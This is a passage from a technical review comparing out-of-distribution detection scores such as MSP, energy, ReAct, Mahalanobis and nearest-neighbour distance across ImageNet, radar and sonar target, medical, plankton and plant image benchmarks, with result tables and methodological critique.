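The four networks differ in size and accuracy as well as design, so these results do not isolate the effect of architecture. Accuracy alone doesn't explain the results either, because in tests by Zhang and colleagues, the transformers classified about 81% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 76% for the ResNet-50, but detected unknowns no better. Zhang and colleagues suspect that most existing scores suit convolutional networks because researchers developed the scores on such networks.

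Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) claim more consistent results for the shaping method in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They assume distributions for the activations on known and unknown images, then derive the shaping function that best separates the two. This function can resemble ReAct's clipping if the unknown activations are Gaussian, and if they have heavier tails, it also sets small activations to zero, as ASH does. This is one reason the ranking of shaping methods could depend on the unknown images.

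Mondal and colleagues use a function made of three straight segments and report that it ranked in the top three of 21 methods on every dataset and architecture they tested. But the function has seven parameters, which they tune on validation data that include unknown images.

### The training recipe

Training can change which score ranks higher. The clearest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without Mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels, and changed little else. Mixup raised accuracy slightly, from 95.5% to 95.8%, but reversed the order of the energy score and the MSP. Over six sets of unknowns from other datasets, the energy score had an average AUROC of 94.5% without Mixup, compared with 93.4% for the MSP. With Mixup, the averages fell to 83.5% for the energy score and 87.8% for the MSP.

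In the held-out-class tests, Mixup made almost no difference, and the energy score still outperformed the MSP by about 1.5 points. The training recipe therefore seems to mainly affect the detection of images that look different. Wang and colleagues suggest that blended labels reduce the magnitude of the features, which the energy score relies on.

Training recipes can also change how well activation shaping works. Zhang and colleagues found that AugMix, which trains on mixtures of altered copies of each image, raised AUROC on ImageNet-1K's near unknowns by 1.5 points for the MSP and 4.0 for ASH. On ImageNet-200, RegMixup, a relative of Mixup, raised the MSP's AUROC by 0.8 points but lowered ASH's by 3.0.

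In Wang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, ReAct lowered the energy score's average from 94.5% to 93.5%. They argue that a well-trained, accurate classifier leaves ReAct little to correct. CIFAR-10's small number of classes is an equally plausible reason, since ReAct did not help on CIFAR-10 in OpenOOD either. Wang and colleagues also found that the best clipping percentile differs between sets of unknowns, so a user who cannot tune it on the unknowns the detector will face may get less than the published gain.

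*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* summarises a larger experiment in which Krumpl and colleagues applied 21 post hoc scores to 56 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet with different recipes. No score was best for every recipe. Detection generally improved with network accuracy, but declined slightly when the accuracy gains came from strong regularisation such as Mixup.

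### Ranks instead of averages

One unusual test set can skew an average AUROC, so in *A Systematic Analysis*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier rank the scores within each test condition and check which differences in rank are larger than chance would produce.

The study used a convolutional network, VGG-13, trained from scratch and a fine-tuned vision transformer, with five runs for each training method. The known sets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, and Tiny ImageNet. The unknown sets were grouped as near, middle or far by their distance from the known images in the feature space of CLIP, a network trained on images and captions. The evaluation measures track how many errors remain as more images are accepted based on their scores.

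A Friedman test first checks whether all the scores could have the same average rank. If the test rejects this, Conover's test compares every pair, and two scores count as tied when their difference is not significant at the 5% level. Score A may be tied with B, and B with C, while A is significantly better than C. Every member of the leading group has to be tied with every other, so if A has the best average rank in this example, the leading group is A and B.

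With VGG-13, the energy score and the maximum logit led most often in the near group. As the unknowns became more distant, scores that use the geometry of the features began to lead. These include CTM, which compares a feature with the class means, and NNGuide, which combines logits with nearest neighbours. With the transformer, no type of score dominated the near group, and ViM and other scores based on residuals led in the far group.

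These results cover only fairly distant unknowns. The near group consists of scenes, textures and similar images, several of which are classed as far in OpenOOD, so it includes no case as close as an unknown tank among known tanks. The 22 main scores also do not include the plain nearest-neighbour distance. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested ReAct and ASH separately, as steps applied before other scores, and only on convolutional networks.

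A further experiment tested whether the scores that suit a new network can be predicted without using any unknown images. A model fitted to the VGG-13 results used eight measurements of neural collapse, taken on the training data, to shortlist about eight scores for each of a group of ResNet-18s. The gap between the best shortlisted score and the best of all 22 was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for CTM, the strongest fixed choice.

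Part of that gain comes from having eight scores to choose from. The shortfall was about 36% smaller than with random shortlists of the same size for near and middle unknowns, and 65% smaller for far ones. The user would still have to pick the right score from the list. The method also did not transfer to less similar networks, since a random shortlist did about as well on 47 ImageNet networks and on fine-tuned transformers.

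## How the scores rank on radar and sonar targets

Radar and sonar studies are much smaller than the photograph benchmarks. Most test one to five scores on one or two datasets. In the two radar studies that compare several scores, one on ships and one on military vehicles, the best score changed depending on which class was held out.

### Ships with one class held out

Awais and colleagues used two sets of satellite radar images, FUSARShip, with a resolution of about 1.5 metres, and OpenSARShip, with a resolution of about 20 metres. Both contain cargo ships, tankers and fishing vessels. In each test they trained a classifier on two of these classes and measured how well each score separated the third class from those two.

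Awais and colleagues took features from six networks pretrained on satellite data. They froze these networks and trained only a small two-layer classifier on the features, using five data splits and five random seeds.

The comparison covers four scores. The MSP is the classifier's highest softmax probability. Dropout variance measures how much the classifier's probabilities vary over ten runs with random units switched off. The other two are Euclidean distances from the new image's frozen features, one to the nearest class mean and one to the mean of all training images. The table gives AUROCs in per cent.

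| Dataset | Unknown class | Images of it | MSP | Dropout variance | Nearest class mean | Overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FUSARShip | Cargo | 1,693 | 62.9 | 51.7 | 59.6 | 55.4 |
| FUSARShip | Fishing | 785 | 42.1 | 49.0 | 66.3 | 58.1 |
| FUSARShip | Tanker | 148 | 42.5 | 50.2 | 87.9 | 86.2 |
| OpenSARShip | Cargo | 5,303 | 45.8 | 49.8 | 57.9 | 55.6 |
| OpenSARShip | Fishing | 139 | 75.0 | 52.0 | 82.9 | 83.7 |
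| OpenSARShip | Tanker | 1,825 | 58.4 | 51.5 | 48.0 | 48.7 |

The counts above swap the paper's printed figures for tankers and fishing vessels, because the printed figures don't match its reported accuracies. With one backbone, the three-class classifier recognised 85.5% of the cargo ships, 81.6% of the tankers and 53.1% of the fishing vessels on FUSARShip. Weighting these accuracies by the swapped counts gives an overall accuracy of 75.6%, close to the reported 75.7%, while the printed counts give 82.5%.

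The distance to the nearest class mean beat the MSP in four of the six tests, averaging an AUROC of 67.1% against 54.4%. With tankers as the unknown class, it led by 45 points on FUSARShip but trailed by 10 points on OpenSARShip, where it did slightly worse than guessing. Resolution may explain part of this reversal. At OpenSARShip's 20-metre resolution, a 200-metre tanker spans only about ten resolution cells, so it may look much like a cargo ship.

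In three of the tests the MSP scored below 50%, so unknown ships usually got higher confidence than known ones. A classifier that knows only cargo ships and fishing vessels may confidently label a large tanker a cargo ship because the tanker looks so unlike a fishing vessel, and be less sure about small cargo ships.

Where the distances worked best, measuring distance from the overall mean did about as well as measuring it from the class means, so the class labels added almost nothing. Kamoi and Kobayashi found the same on photographs. The unknown ships may therefore have differed from all the training images in some general way, such as size or the look of the surrounding sea. Both of the strongest results came from the rarest class. If its few images came from only a few satellite passes, the distances might partly have detected the scene rather than the ship.

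### How far to trust the ship results

Each AUROC in the table is the highest of six, because Awais and colleagues picked the best backbone separately for each score. This makes all the figures optimistic, but it cannot explain the largest gap, which occurred on FUSARShip when tankers were treated as unknown. There, the distance reached 87.9% on the Prithvi backbone, and the MSP did not exceed 42.5% on any backbone. The distance therefore led by at least 45 points on Prithvi. The 3-point gap when cargo ships were treated as unknown is less reliable, since the order could differ on the other backbones.

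A user could not have known to choose Prithvi, because it had the lowest balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) of the six backbones on FUSARShip with all three classes known, at 47.2%. The most accurate backbone was SARDet100K, pretrained to detect objects in radar images, at 73.4%. Accuracy on the known classes was also a poor predictor of which unknown classes would be easy to detect. SARDet100K separated the two known classes best when cargo ships were unknown, which was a hard case for every score. It separated them worst when tankers were unknown, which was the easiest case for the distance-based scores.

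The paper also defines its AUROC inconsistently, first as the separation of held-out ships from known ones and elsewhere as the separation of wrong labels from right ones, which would count mislabelled known ships as positives along with the unknowns. Its average-precision figures fit the first definition. Average precision is the share of flagged images that are positive, averaged over thresholds, and for a random score it equals the share of positives in the data. With fishing vessels unknown on OpenSARShip, dropout variance was nearly random and had an average precision of 2.3%. That is close to the 1.9% of images that show fishing vessels, whereas including mislabelled known ships would raise the share of positives to about 24%.

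In the same test, the distance to the overall mean had an AUROC of 83.7% but an average precision of 23.5%, so at a typical threshold most of the ships it flagged would be from known classes. Precision is low because fishing vessels are rare.

Awais and colleagues did not test the energy score, ReAct or the Mahalanobis distance. The energy score can rank images exactly as the MSP does when there are two known classes, but these small classifiers were trained for too few steps to guarantee the same ranking.

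### MSTAR with less training data

Lee and Kim compared more scores on the ten military vehicles of MSTAR. They trained A-ConvNet, a small convolutional network designed for radar images, with strong label smoothing. With five classes, the target probability was 0.68 for the correct vehicle and 0.08 for each of the others, instead of 1 and 0. Smoothing changes how the features cluster, so the results may not match those of a network trained without it.

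The five scores are the Mahalanobis distance, ViM, the nearest-neighbour distance, and two that are new here, the correlation score and OpenMax. The correlation score is the average correlation between the new image's feature vector and those of the training images. OpenMax fits a Weibull distribution to the distances between training features and their class centre, then uses that distribution to move some of the classifier's probability to an extra "unknown" class.

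In the first experiment, the known vehicles were the 2S1 howitzer, the BMP2 infantry fighting vehicle, the BRDM2 scout car, and the BTR60 and BTR70 personnel carriers. Lee and Kim reduced the training set in steps from all 1,784 images to 5% of them. The table gives AUROCs in per cent. They ran two variants of ViM, which differed by less than two points, and the ViM figures here are for the one that did better with the full training set.

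| Training images | Correlation | OpenMax | Mahalanobis | ViM | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,784 (100%) | 92.1 | 84.7 | 92.9 | 79.3 | 94.6 |
| 893 (50%) | 90.4 | 81.5 | 92.2 | 72.6 | 94.1 |
| 448 (25%) | 80.7 | 74.2 | 91.0 | 74.5 | 87.8 |
| 180 (10%) | 72.6 | 74.1 | 84.9 | 72.3 | 79.2 |
| 90 (5%) | 53.2 | 55.1 | 79.9 | 54.6 | 59.6 |

The nearest-neighbour distance did slightly better with at least half the data. With 448 images or fewer, the Mahalanobis distance was best, and with 90 images it led by 20 points. This fits the earlier suggestion that the Mahalanobis distance makes better use of few images. The result with 90 images is surprising, though, because their covariance has a rank of at most 85 and may have no inverse.

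Lee and Kim also tested a fixed threshold for each class, set at the most extreme value among that class's training images. The next table shows the percentage of known vehicles accepted and the percentage of unknown vehicles rejected using each score.

| Training images | Mahalanobis, known accepted | Mahalanobis, unknown rejected | Nearest neighbours, known accepted | Nearest neighbours, unknown rejected |
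|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,784 | 98.7 | 8.7 | 69.1 | 95.8 |
| 893 | 98.4 | 25.6 | 56.2 | 97.9 |
| 448 | 85.3 | 79.6 | 63.2 | 90.0 |
| 180 | 1.9 | 100 | 70.9 | 72.3 |
| 90 | 0.7 | 100 | 99.1 | 2.4 |

With 180 images, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 84.9% but rejected 98% of the known vehicles. The earlier formulas predict this gap between training images and new ones. With the full training set, the threshold instead let through 91% of the unknowns, possibly because a single odd training image can raise the maximum a lot. The AUROC doesn't reflect either failure, so a user who copied the best score from the first table and set the threshold this way could get a useless detector.

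### Changing which vehicles are known

The second experiment kept 25% of the data and changed the known vehicles. The other group of five is the D7 bulldozer, the T62 and T72 tanks, the ZIL131 truck and the ZSU23 anti-aircraft gun. Vehicles not listed as known were unknowns.

| Known vehicles | Correlation | OpenMax | Mahalanobis | ViM | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2S1, BMP2, BRDM2, BTR60, BTR70 | 80.7 | 74.2 | 91.0 | 74.5 | 87.8 |
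| D7, T62, T72, ZIL131, ZSU23 | 65.6 | 61.5 | 44.9 | 52.3 | 63.1 |
| 2S1, BRDM2, BTR60, T62, T72 | 82.8 | 63.6 | 71.6 | 72.1 | 84.0 |
| All except 2S1, BMP2, BTR70 | 86.8 | 61.5 | 46.3 | 59.7 | 91.1 |
| 2S1, BMP2, BRDM2 | 91.0 | 88.2 | 91.8 | 87.3 | 93.7 |
| Average | 81.4 | 69.8 | 69.1 | 69.2 | 83.9 |

The first two rows swap the known and unknown groups. This swap spoiled the separation by MSP described at the start, and it hurt every score here too. The result for the Mahalanobis distance fell from 91.0% to 44.9%, and the best score reached only 65.6%. The problem therefore seems to lie in the features and not just in the softmax. This may be because a bulldozer, a truck and a tank are easy to tell apart, so the network could separate them without learning the finer details that distinguish a personnel carrier from other vehicles.

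The nearest-neighbour distance ranked first in three rows and second in the other two. The Mahalanobis distance ranked first only in the first row, which is the group of vehicles that Lee and Kim used throughout the first experiment. Its large lead with 90 images may therefore depend on that group. This study doesn't show whether it would also lead with 90 images of the other vehicles.

In the two worst results for the Mahalanobis distance, the known classes include the bulldozer, both tanks, the truck and the anti-aircraft gun. If one of these classes varied much more than the rest, it would inflate the pooled covariance and make unknown vehicles look close to every class mean. The nearest-neighbour distance has no shared covariance, and it reached 91.1% in the fourth row, compared with 46.3% for the Mahalanobis distance. Lee and Kim did not test this explanation.

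The results include no measure of spread between training runs, so gaps of two or three points could be due to chance. The OpenMax AUROC is identical to four decimal places in the second and fourth rows, although the FPR95s differ widely, which suggests a copying error in one of the rows.

### Scoring differences between features

Lee and Kim's own method replaces each feature vector with its differences from the training vectors, which they call residuals. These are unrelated to the residual in ViM. For a new image, the simplest version works as follows:

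1. Subtract from the feature vector the mean of its own entries and divide by their standard deviation, which gives v.
2. Do the same for the training features of each class, and subtract each of them from v.
3. Compute a statistic of the entries of each difference, such as their variance, and average it over a sample of the class's training images.
4. Compare the average with the values that training images of that class give among themselves.
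5. Reject the image if it falls outside the accepted range for every class.

If ρ is the correlation between two standardised vectors, the variance of their difference is 2(1 − ρ), so the variance contains the same information as the correlation. A correlation of 0.95 gives a variance of 0.1, and a correlation of 0.2 gives 1.6. Accordingly, the correlation score had an AUROC of 92.1% with the full training set whether Lee and Kim computed it from the features or their differences.

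Differences are more useful as input to some of the other methods. They raised OpenMax's AUROC in all nine settings, for example from 84.7% to 91.3% with the full training set, but lowered the nearest-neighbour distance's AUROC in eight.

The Mahalanobis distance changed the most. With the full training set, its result rose from 92.9% to 97.0%, the best in the study. With all the known vehicles except the 2S1, BMP2 and BTR70, it rose from 46.3% to 87.1%. But with 90 training images, it fell from 79.9% to 70.2%. Lee and Kim suspect this drop came from using only 10% of the training features, which they did to save time. With 90 images, some classes have only 12 or 13, so 10% of a class is about one image.

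The way they combined the results for each class into one AUROC may also have contributed. They converted each value to its percentile among the training values, so all images beyond the training range get about the same percentile, no matter how far beyond it they are. With few training images, many new images of known vehicles probably also fall outside that range, and the score then cannot separate them from the unknowns.

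Lee and Kim argue that subtraction removes the ground clutter that two images share. This could help when both vehicles stand on similar ground. But if a known vehicle appears on new ground, the difference between the two backgrounds remains, and the vehicle may look unfamiliar. They acknowledge that subtraction also cannot remove random noise.

### A few images per class

*A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* trains a ResNet-18 backbone on about 100,000 unlabelled radar images, 90% of which show ships and none of which show MSTAR vehicles. It then trains a small classifier on top of the backbone to recognize seven of the ten MSTAR types, using 1 to 25 images of each. The only score it tests is the MSP with a temperature of 100, which depends almost entirely on how far the top logit exceeds the average logit.

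The table gives AUROCs in per cent, averaged over 250 random runs. The first number in each cell is for ordinary training, and the second is for outlier exposure with the unlabelled radar images as the outliers.

| Unknown images | 1 per class | 10 per class | 25 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out MSTAR vehicles | 54.1 / 56.0 | 70.2 / 76.2 | 81.7 / 84.0 |
| Synthetic vehicles on roads | 59.6 / 93.2 | 58.8 / 96.6 | 68.3 / 97.3 |
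| Synthetic vehicles on grass | 44.8 / 87.9 | 44.2 / 88.1 | 52.5 / 87.2 |
| Random noise | 42.1 / 98.5 | 21.7 / 99.6 | 21.3 / 99.5 |
| Handwritten digits | 15.1 / 94.1 | 16.6 / 96.3 | 22.2 / 95.8 |

With ordinary training and 25 images per class, the score worked best on held-out vehicles, which should be the hardest unknowns to detect. It detected them fairly well but gave noise and digits higher scores than most known vehicles. A detector that succeeds on held-out vehicles may therefore still fail to reject a corrupted image.

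Outlier exposure reversed this order and almost completely fixed the detection of noise and digits. It helped much less with held-out vehicles, improving their detection by only 2 to 6 points. The ship images used as outliers evidently helped the classifier detect inputs far from MSTAR, but did little to help it distinguish one vehicle from another.

In an earlier study, *Training SAR-ATR Models for Reliable Operation in Open-World Environments*, Inkawhich, Davis and colleagues (2021) used the SAMPLE dataset, which pairs real images of ten MSTAR vehicle types with simulated ones. They adversarially altered the outliers during training to make them harder for the network to recognize as unfamiliar. They report that this nearly doubled detection performance over their baseline in key settings. Like ordinary outlier exposure, the method requires retraining, so its gains provide little evidence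 about which post hoc score to choose.

A Gaussian mixture model describes features with several overlapping Gaussian clusters, which could suit a vehicle whose radar image changes with the viewing angle. On the SAMPLE+ challenge problems, pipelines that fit these mixtures to features from a network's intermediate layers beat a baseline by more than ten percentage points at rejecting clutter and unfamiliar vehicles. The pipelines used no out-of-distribution images for fitting.

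### Known vehicles under new conditions

A radar detector must also handle known vehicles that look different because of the sensor or the viewing angle. Rainey and colleagues studied this with the nearest-neighbour distance. They trained ResNet-20 networks on simulated SAMPLE images with heavy added noise and set the threshold to flag about 1% of such images. Their tests included no unknown vehicles. The table gives the range over the four networks they examined in detail, with k = 1.

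| Test images | Flagged as unfamiliar | Correctly classified among those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| New simulated images with the same noise | 1.3–1.6% | 69–83% |
| Simulated images without noise | 48–92% | 92–98% |
| Real images from similar elevations | 16–32% | 52–78% |
| Real images from about 30° elevation | 82–96% | 25–80% |
| Photographs of objects, and pure noise | 100% | not applicable |

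The distance-based detector flagged up to 92% of the clean simulated images, although the networks classified nearly all of them correctly. At 30° elevation, the most accurate of the four networks classified 80.7% of the 114 images correctly, but the detector flagged 109 images. Rejecting those 109 would have discarded 87 correct labels.

The distance gave some warning of errors. On real images from similar elevations, the networks correctly classified 76% to 92% of the images the detector accepted and 52% to 78% of those it flagged. But this was the only dataset on which a network's accuracy correlated significantly with the share of images the detector accepted, and the correlation across all 50 networks was weak, at 0.36.

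The few-shot study found a similar conflict with its temperature-scaled MSP. Known vehicles seen from 30° got scores about as low as held-out vehicles seen from a familiar angle. A threshold that rejects most held-out vehicles would therefore also reject most known ones at 30°, and a looser threshold would accept many held-out vehicles.

On the ship data, by contrast, rejection would usually be right. When Awais and colleagues trained on OpenSARShip and tested on FUSARShip, balanced accuracy was 30% to 33%, no better than guessing among three classes. Yet the distance to the nearest class mean separated wrong predictions from right ones with an AUROC of only 45% to 58%, depending on the backbone. When they trained on FUSARShip and tested on OpenSARShip, the AUROC ranged from 35% to 76%. A distance that detects unfamiliar images may therefore still be poor at identifying wrong predictions.

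### ReAct on radar and sonar

The clearest use of ReAct on radar images is a competition entry by Xu, Han and colleagues (2024), described in *Technical report on target classification in SAR track*. They fine-tuned a large Swin transformer on 1,500 images in seven classes of ocean and weather phenomena, such as internal waves, rainfall and slicks that resemble oil spills. Some of the 1,000 test images came from other classes.

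Adding ReAct and the energy score raised accuracy on the competition's test data from 97.3% to 98.7%. Both were added in the same step, so ReAct may have contributed little of the gain. Part of the gain could also come from being able to reject images at all, if the earlier version had no way to do so.

A second experiment varies only ReAct. Without it, accuracy was 99.0% and the report rates the handling of unknown images as "Low". With clipping at the 90th percentile, accuracy was 99.2% and the rating was "High". These figures come from the training dataset. The report does not explain how it assigned the ratings and gives no AUROC or FPR95, so no ablation measures how much ReAct improves detection.

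The only direct comparison with ReAct on sonar involves Null Space Analysis, which rejects an image when too much of its feature vector lies in directions that don't affect the last layer's output. *Null Space Analysis for Detecting Unknown Objects During Automatic Target Recognition Tasks* (Cook, Khoury et al., 2023) applies it to sonar targets and reports that it outperformed similar methods. These included ReAct and SSD, a self-supervised outlier detector, according to the survey *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics* (Aubard, Madureira et al., 2024), which gives the ranking but no figures.

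This result only weakly supports the argument that scores based on the logits miss useful information when there are few classes, because Null Space Analysis changes how the network is trained and ReAct does not. Beating ReAct also does not show that the method is better than distance scores, since Cook and colleagues' original version performed worse than nearest neighbours on CIFAR-10.

In their survey, Aubard and colleagues found only four studies of out-of-distribution detection on sonar. They describe three of these as proposing new losses or training procedures, so those three don't help to rank the energy score, the Mahalanobis distance and the nearest-neighbour distance on sonar images.

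### Missing comparisons

The next table summarises the five radar studies that give results for individual scores. For Lee and Kim, it shows the scores that performed best on plain features, without the differences.

| Study | Known classes | Images of known classes | Scores tested | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awais and colleagues | 2 of 3 ship types | 933 to 7,128, including test images | MSP, dropout variance, two Euclidean distances | A distance in four of six tests, MSP in two |
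| Lee and Kim | 3 to 7 vehicles | 90 to 1,784 for training | Correlation, OpenMax, Mahalanobis, ViM, nearest neighbours | Nearest neighbours in five of nine settings, Mahalanobis in three, correlation in one |
| *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* | 7 vehicles | 7 to 175 for training | MSP with high temperature | Only one tested |
| Rainey and colleagues | 10 vehicles | 806 simulated for training | Nearest neighbours | Only one tested |
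| Xu and colleagues | 7 ocean and weather phenomena | 1,500 for training | Energy score with and without ReAct | ReAct, by rating only |

Most pairs of the main scores are missing from these studies, as the next table shows.

| | Energy score | ReAct | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | Never compared | Never compared | Euclidean version only, on ships | Never compared |
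| Energy score | | Ratings only, on ocean phenomena | Never compared | Never compared |
| ReAct | | | Never compared | Never compared |
| Mahalanobis | | | | Compared on MSTAR |

Lee and Kim list the energy score and ReAct as available methods but did not run them, and they show the MSP only in scatter plots. None of the five studies tested ASH or SCALE, so they provide no evidence on whether the large gains from activation shaping on ImageNet carry over to radar targets.

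None of the radar or sonar studies used infrared images. Their rankings may not hold for infrared images, which have no speckle and in which a vehicle's appearance changes with its temperature. A tank with a hot engine can look quite different from the same tank after a cold night, so a score based on distance to the training images might flag it as unknown.

Lee and Kim's five groups of known vehicles would be a good test for filling the gaps in the radar results. The MSP, the energy score and ReAct could be run on the same networks without further training. This would show whether these logit-based scores fail on the same groups of vehicles as the Mahalanobis distance. If they fail on different groups, combining the two kinds of score could help.

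## How the scores rank on medical, plankton and plant images

The radar and sonar studies do not compare most pairs of scores. Researchers in medicine and biology have run much broader comparisons, some with more than 20 scores on the same networks. Several of their classifiers have as few known classes as a radar classifier.

### Three medical benchmarks

Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, tested 24 post hoc scores on three sets of medical images:

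- MIDOG has microscope images of tumour tissue in three classes: dividing cells, cells that resemble them, and other tissue. The near unknowns come from other types of tumour.
- PhaKIR has video frames from gallbladder operations in seven classes: six surgical instruments and "no instrument". The near unknowns are frames from other recordings with different instruments.
- OASIS-3 has magnetic resonance (MRI) scans of the brain in two classes, cognitively normal and Alzheimer's disease. The near unknowns are scans with strokes or tumours, and X-ray (CT) scans of the brain.

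The table gives AUROCs in per cent for near unknowns. The last column comes from the same code on the ImageNet-1K benchmark of OpenOOD.

| Score | MIDOG | PhaKIR | OASIS-3 | Medical average | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 55.9 | 50.2 | 53.5 | 53.2 | 76.0 |
| Energy score | 56.9 | 40.2 | 49.4 | 48.8 | 76.4 |
| ReAct | 57.4 | 48.4 | 70.2 | 58.7 | 77.4 |
| SCALE | 55.7 | 39.0 | 84.3 | 59.7 | 81.4 |
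| Nearest neighbours | 61.6 | 55.4 | 97.7 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 63.2 | 76.5 | 96.2 | 78.6 | 55.4 |
| ViM | 62.7 | 81.1 | 98.4 | 80.7 | 72.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance, several layers | 91.8 | 97.1 | 99.5 | 96.1 | 54.5 |

The scores rank in almost the reverse of their order on ImageNet. The two Mahalanobis scores are the worst in the table on photographs but among the best on medical images, where the energy score averages slightly worse than random guessing.

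The multi-layer score had an unfair advantage because Gutbrod and colleagues tuned its layer weights on validation images from the same near-unknown datasets as the test images, a practice OpenOOD avoids. They also used the validation images to choose k for the nearest-neighbour distance and the percentile for ReAct, but a single number can be fitted to the unknowns much less closely than a set of layer weights. The plain Mahalanobis distance has no setting to tune, so tuning does not explain its lead over the energy score.

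They trained only one classifier for each benchmark, so the results have no measure of spread between training runs.

### A new tumour or a new scanner

Two of the seven near-unknown sets for MIDOG have the same institute, scanner and staining protocol as the training images and differ only in tumour type. The other five also differ in scanner or stain. *OpenMIBOOD* lists results for each set, so the two groups can be averaged separately.

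| Score | New tumour only | New tumour and new scanner or stain |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 56.9 | 55.5 |
| Energy score | 57.9 | 56.4 |
| ReAct | 58.8 | 56.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.9 | 63.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 58.1 | 65.3 |
| ViM | 56.3 | 65.2 |
| Mahalanobis distance, several layers | 72.6 | 99.5 |

When only the tumour changes, the first six scores are within three points of each other. With only 251 known test images, chance alone could shift each AUROC by about two points. The distance-based scores lead clearly only when the scanner or the stain also changes.

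The multi-layer score also separated images of known tumour cells taken with a different scanner from the original images, with an AUROC of 99.2%. Gutbrod and colleagues conclude that the score mainly detects changes in how the images were made, because it uses early layers that respond to edges and colours. They count this as a success, since a medical classifier may be unreliable on images from a new scanner. Under OpenOOD's rules, the same result would count as rejecting known objects.

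Even the "new tumour" images are unusual as unknowns, because they show dividing cells, lookalikes and other tissue, which the classifier's three labels already cover. A radar image of an unknown tank, by contrast, has no correct label among the known vehicles.

There is a similar doubt about the brain scan results. ViM separated scans showing strokes from the known scans with an AUROC of 98.2%, compared with 55.8% for the energy score. But it did almost as well, at 97.6%, on scans of normal and Alzheimer's patients from a scanner that Gutbrod and colleagues had left out of training. The stroke scans came from other research cohorts, so ViM may have recognised where a scan came from rather than the damage to the brain.

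The OASIS-3 results also test the earlier derivation for two classes. The MSP, a temperature-scaled MSP and the entropy-based GEN score had identical AUROCs of 53.5%, as they must when there are only two probabilities that add up to one. The energy score differed, at 49.4%, probably because the weight decay of one millionth was too weak to shrink the sum of the two weight vectors.

### Confident mistakes in surgical video

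The energy score's worst result was on PhaKIR, against frames of robotic instruments in kidney operations on pigs. Its AUROC was 14.4%, so it rated an unknown instrument as more familiar than a known one in about 86% of comparisons. On the same frames, the Mahalanobis distance reached 94.8%, ViM 91.7% and the nearest-neighbour distance only 40.9%.

The classifier tended to label these instruments as graspers. Its average probability for that label was 94% on the unknown frames, compared with 79% on known frames it labelled as graspers. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that the network assigns this label to instruments that do not clearly belong to any other class. The features of the unknown frames also clustered near the grasper class, so a nearest-neighbour search could easily find close matches for them.

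The Mahalanobis distance no longer ranked first when the out-of-distribution images showed other instruments in the same kind of gallbladder operation. Its AUROC was 58.3%, compared with 60.8% for the energy score, 64.2% for nearest neighbours and 68.4% for ViM.

The way PhaKIR divides its videos probably lowers many of these figures. The known test frames all come from one operation that was not used in training. The frames with surgical smoke, which test known instruments under new conditions, come from five operations, four of which supplied the training frames. With moderate smoke, the AUROC was 24.0% for nearest neighbours and 38.3% for the Mahalanobis distance, so the smoky frames tended to score as more familiar than the clear ones.

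Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that smoke is poorly detected because it often lies away from the instrument, in parts of the image to which the network gives little weight. That would explain an AUROC near 50%, but not one far below it. A more likely reason is that the smoky frames show the same patients and lighting as the training frames. If so, the distances partly measure whether the network was trained on frames from the same operation.

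### Plankton

In *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition*, Han, He and colleagues (2025) tested 22 scores on images of plankton and other particles from Daya Bay in southern China. They divided the 92 categories into 54 known classes, 26 less important kinds of plankton as near unknowns, and 12 kinds of bubbles, fragments and particles as far unknowns. All these images come from one collection, so the near test changes the class but keeps the source much the same. For a second far test, they used photographs and handwritten digits from seven standard datasets.

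They trained nine networks from scratch, three times each, and reported each score on the network where it did best. The table gives AUROCs in per cent and names the chosen networks.

| Score | Near | Bubbles and particles | Photographs and digits | Network for near | Network for far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViM | 96.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 | DenseNet-169 | DenseNet-201 |
| Nearest neighbours | 94.9 | 95.2 | 98.1 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 |
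| Energy score | 94.7 | 87.5 | 94.1 | DenseNet-121 | ViT |
| MSP | 94.4 | 93.5 | 87.6 | DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-201 |
| ReAct | 93.7 | 92.6 | 83.8 | ResNet-18 | DenseNet-201 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 93.4 | 96.7 | 100.0 | DenseNet-169 | DenseNet-169 |

ViM was the best score overall, but on near unknowns it beat the energy score by only 1.6 points of AUROC. FPR95 on the near unknowns was 23.1% for ViM, 23.6% for the energy score and 44.6% for the Mahalanobis distance. The distance-based scores did better than the energy score on far unknowns.

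As in the ship study, choosing the best network separately for each score makes every figure optimistic and makes it hard to measure how much the scores depend on the network. The conflict between near and far unknowns is sharpest for the energy score. It did best on near unknowns with a DenseNet, but on far unknowns with ViT, a transformer that was also the least accurate classifier of the nine (90.5%, compared with about 95% to 96% for the others). A user would have to give up accuracy to get the energy score's far result. The Mahalanobis distance did best with the same DenseNet in both tests.

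In contrast, *CORE* reports that scores computed from features have the largest performance gap between convolutional networks and transformers, and that scores computed from logits are the most consistent. The two results are compatible if the distances work well across convolutional networks but not on transformers. None of the distances in the plankton table did best on ViT.

### Apple leaves and insects

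Shah's apple-leaf classifier had 644 to 2,626 training images for each of its five classes. Without fine-tuning, the energy score (AUROC 51.6%) and the MSP (48.2%) were close to chance even at separating cars from leaves.

Shah also measured the cosine distance from each flower to its five nearest training images. On the original classifier, this distance had an AUROC of 81%, at least 23 points above either logit-based score. The exact lead is unclear because the paper gives the MSP's AUROC on flowers as 41.5% in its table and 58% in its text. The two figures add up to almost 100%, which suggests that one calculation reversed the sign of the score. After energy fine-tuning with outlier images, the distance still led, at 98% against 95%.

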